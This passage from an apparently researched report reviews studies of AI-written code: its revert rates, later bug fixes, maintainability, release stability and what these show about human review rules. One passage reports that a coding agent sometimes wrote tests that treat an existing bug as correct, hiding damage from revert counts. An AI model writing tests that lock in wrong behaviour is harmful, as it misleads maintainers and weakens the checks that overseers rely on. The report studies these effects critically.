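| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI reviewer | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the average load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but gave about twice as many approvals without comment. Some of those approvals may still have followed a careful reading, a caveat that also applies to the evidence on habituation.

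The researchers estimate that by April 2026 the company's average developer was writing 1.8 times as many pull requests as before using AI, and 1.4 times as many reverts. Reverts therefore fell by about a fifth as a share of pull requests.

After each pull request was merged, the researchers checked whether its author opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. This happened about five percentage points more often after AI-written pull requests. But people who had just merged AI-written work were busier in general, and also opened pull requests for new features about five points more often. After accounting for this extra activity, the difference in bug fixes was 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

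This test counts any bug fix an author opened within a week of a pull request, whether or not the fix was related to the earlier change. Authors opened such a fix for 45.5% of pull requests, and the unrelated fixes can hide a small real effect. The margin of error, estimated from the published figures, is about two percentage points either way. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked whether each fix repaired the earlier change and found a gap of 1.4 points between agents' work and people's, which this test could have missed.

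Bug fixes also grew faster than other work, to 2.6 times as many per developer. Developers may have been fixing old bugs that nobody had had time for, or new ones that AI had introduced. The researchers could not tell which, because they did not have the company's issue tracker. They also had no data on incidents or maintainability, and conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

### Is AI-assisted code harder to maintain?

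*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The study dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file and compared the projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file.

In the first month, developers added three to five times as many lines of code as expected. The gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from a static analyser rose by 30%, and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%. Both increases lasted. The amount of duplicated code did not clearly change.

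Most of the extra warnings appeared because there was more code. Once He and colleagues adjusted for project size, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, so a project that grew as fast without it might have had about as many. Complexity was still 9% higher than in comparable projects, which suggests that the AI-written code was harder to follow line for line.

More complex code also slowed later work, but probably not enough to explain why the early gain disappeared. The researchers estimate that complexity would have had to rise by about 300% to cancel the boost from Cursor. They think many developers tried the tool, became frustrated and used it less. Where developers clearly kept using it, warnings and complexity rose even more.

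Complexity scores only suggest that the next developer will have more trouble. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this directly with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new developers working without AI each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase.

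The new developers took about as long and produced code of about the same quality whether or not the first developer had used AI. The AI users in the first phase had finished in 31% less time at the median, with no measurable harm to the next developer's work. Borg and colleagues could not rule out small effects in either direction. Their experiment covered a single handover of one application, so it can't show what happens when a team adds AI-written code for years. They name the build-up of unnecessary code as a risk for later studies to examine.

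### Failures after release

*Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025), published in September, presented a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals that included questions about releases. DORA's own summary of the results (2025) links AI use to faster delivery, but often with less stability. Harvey, who leads the programme, told TechTarget that the improvements were real but not huge. DORA reports them in standard deviations, which compare the change with the usual spread among respondents, so they can't be converted into a number of failed releases.

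Harvey and DeBellis conclude that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, so strong teams gain more from it than struggling ones. That would explain why results differ between companies. However, the survey relies on self-reports, and a single survey can't show whether AI made releases less stable or whether teams with unstable releases turned to AI.

Two companies that sell tools to software teams have published figures from 2026. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* associates AI use with 54% more bugs per developer and 243% more incidents per pull request. Pull requests were also 51% larger, but incidents would still have more than doubled relative to the amount of code. If that held across the industry, it would be the strongest evidence of harm so far. But Faros AI sells software for measuring these problems, and a year earlier it had reported only 9%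 more bugs per developer.

CircleCI, which runs automated checks for other companies, reports an improvement during 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in its newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), draws on more than 22 million runs of those checks in August. The share of runs that passed on teams' main code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken code sooner, but most teams were still not delivering any faster. These figures are consistent with a rise in incidents, because faulty code can pass its tests.

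Microsoft's .NET project reverted only 3 of the 535 agent pull requests it merged over ten months (Toub, 2026, *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime*). The agent's true revert rate could plausibly be between 0.1% and 1.6%, and the top of that range is twice the rate for other changes. The count may also be slightly low, because it includes only reverts with the word "revert" in the title.

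This record comes from a project with strict human oversight. Agents open pull requests only when a maintainer asks for them, and the team refuses to compromise on review. The result may not hold where fewer people read the code.

Toub also notes that the agent sometimes writes a test that treats an existing bug as correct. A later fix then makes the test fail and looks like a mistake, and a revert count would miss this damage. Tests made up about two-thirds of the lines the agent added, compared with half in a sample of pull requests written by people, so reviewers have to read the tests as carefully as the program itself.

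### Why the results differ

| Source | AI tools | Code | Measure of quality | How long the researchers followed the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* | Cursor, then Claude Code, to April 2026 | One company's private code | Reverts, and fixes by the same author | Up to two weeks for fixes |
| He and colleagues | Cursor, 2024–25 | 806 open-source projects | Warnings and complexity | About six months |
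| Borg and colleagues | Assistants from late 2024 | One Java web application | Time and quality of the next change | One later task |
| Microsoft | Copilot coding agent, 2025–26 | .NET | Reverts | Up to ten months |
| DORA | Whatever respondents used in 2025 | Many organisations | Respondents' own reports | Not followed |

The Cursor study and the study of the company's target probably differ in their results mainly because they measured different things. The Cursor study did not count reverts, and the company study did not measure complexity. The method is unlikely to explain the difference, since Hao He led both studies and both used the same basic method. Code can work well today and still be hard to change in two years, so both results could be true of the same project.

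The open-source projects and the company also differed in size and code review. At least half of the projects that adopted Cursor had three or fewer contributors and had received 18 or fewer pull requests in their whole history. Many probably had little code review even before adopting it. The company had several hundred engineers, and AI reviewers eventually covered most of its changes. Open-source developers can also drop a tool as soon as it annoys them, which may be why their gains in speed faded while the company's grew.

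Tools changed quickly over this period. Cursor made its agent the default mode only in February 2025, after most of the open-source projects had adopted the editor. Developers at the company were using much stronger models by early 2026. Newer models may write simpler code, but none of these studies tested that. The recovery in CircleCI's figures could also be due to better models, or to teams learning to work with them.

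Maintainability may take the longest to assess. At the company, the share of pull requests written by AI rose fastest after November 2025, so much of that code was less than six months old when the records ended. Few developers had needed to change it by then, and the results would not include any trouble developers had with it later.

### How much of this applies to repair patches?

Nearly all these studies cover all kinds of AI-written code, not just repairs. New features make a program larger, and most of the extra warnings in the Cursor study came from that kind of growth. A repair patch usually changes a few lines, so it should add far fewer warnings. But it changes code people already depend on, and AI reviewers are worse at spotting bugs in fixes than in new features.

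*Beyond Bug Fixes* found structural warnings in code after agents had fixed bugs, which suggests that small fixes can also make code harder to maintain. The study did not track whether later developers had trouble with the fixes.

None of the measures in the first table counts the faults that repair patches remove, so a team that tracks only reverts and later fixes will see the new faults a tool introduces but not the old ones it fixes. Of the 464 agent pull requests at .NET that were linked to an issue, 93 addressed one more than two years old. Maintainers had agreed that these issues deserved attention, but nobody had found the time to fix them.

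A code-repair tool can reduce the number of faults in a program and still leave its users worse off. Suppose it fixes 100 old faults that would each have wasted one hour, but introduces five new ones that each waste 30. The tool saves users 100 hours and loses them 150. Faults that a team has put off fixing for years are likely to be minor, so a tool that works through a backlog is worthwhile only if it introduces very few serious faults.

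### How much does it show about oversight rules?

None of these studies compares one acceptance rule with another. At the company whose output doubled, people reviewed a smaller share of changes while the AI models improved and the pull requests grew larger. The revert rate may have stayed steady because the AI reviewers replaced human reviewers well, because better models made up for weaker review, or because developers skipped review mainly for safe changes. The steady rate therefore does not show that the missing human reviews were unnecessary.

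The low revert rates for Meta's RADAR and Anthropic's Claude Code team raise similar problems, and the dispute over Amazon's sign-off rule has produced no figures on quality. Other companies are also changing several things at once. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify reviewed its testing, monitoring and ability to undo changes as AI increased the number of merges. If Spotify's failures become rarer, it will be hard to tell how much is due to the new controls and how much to better AI.

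A large company could learn more by using the doubled-output study's method to test a review rule. Different teams could stop requiring human review for one type of patch in different months. The company would then calculate how each team's number of faults changed after it stopped, and subtract the change over the same months in teams that still required review.

To compare software quality before and after the new rule, someone would have to check a random sample of merged patches from every team, using the same method both times. Reverts are not a reliable measure because people who read fewer patches also notice fewer faults. The revert rate might therefore fall because of the new rule even if more bad patches were getting through.
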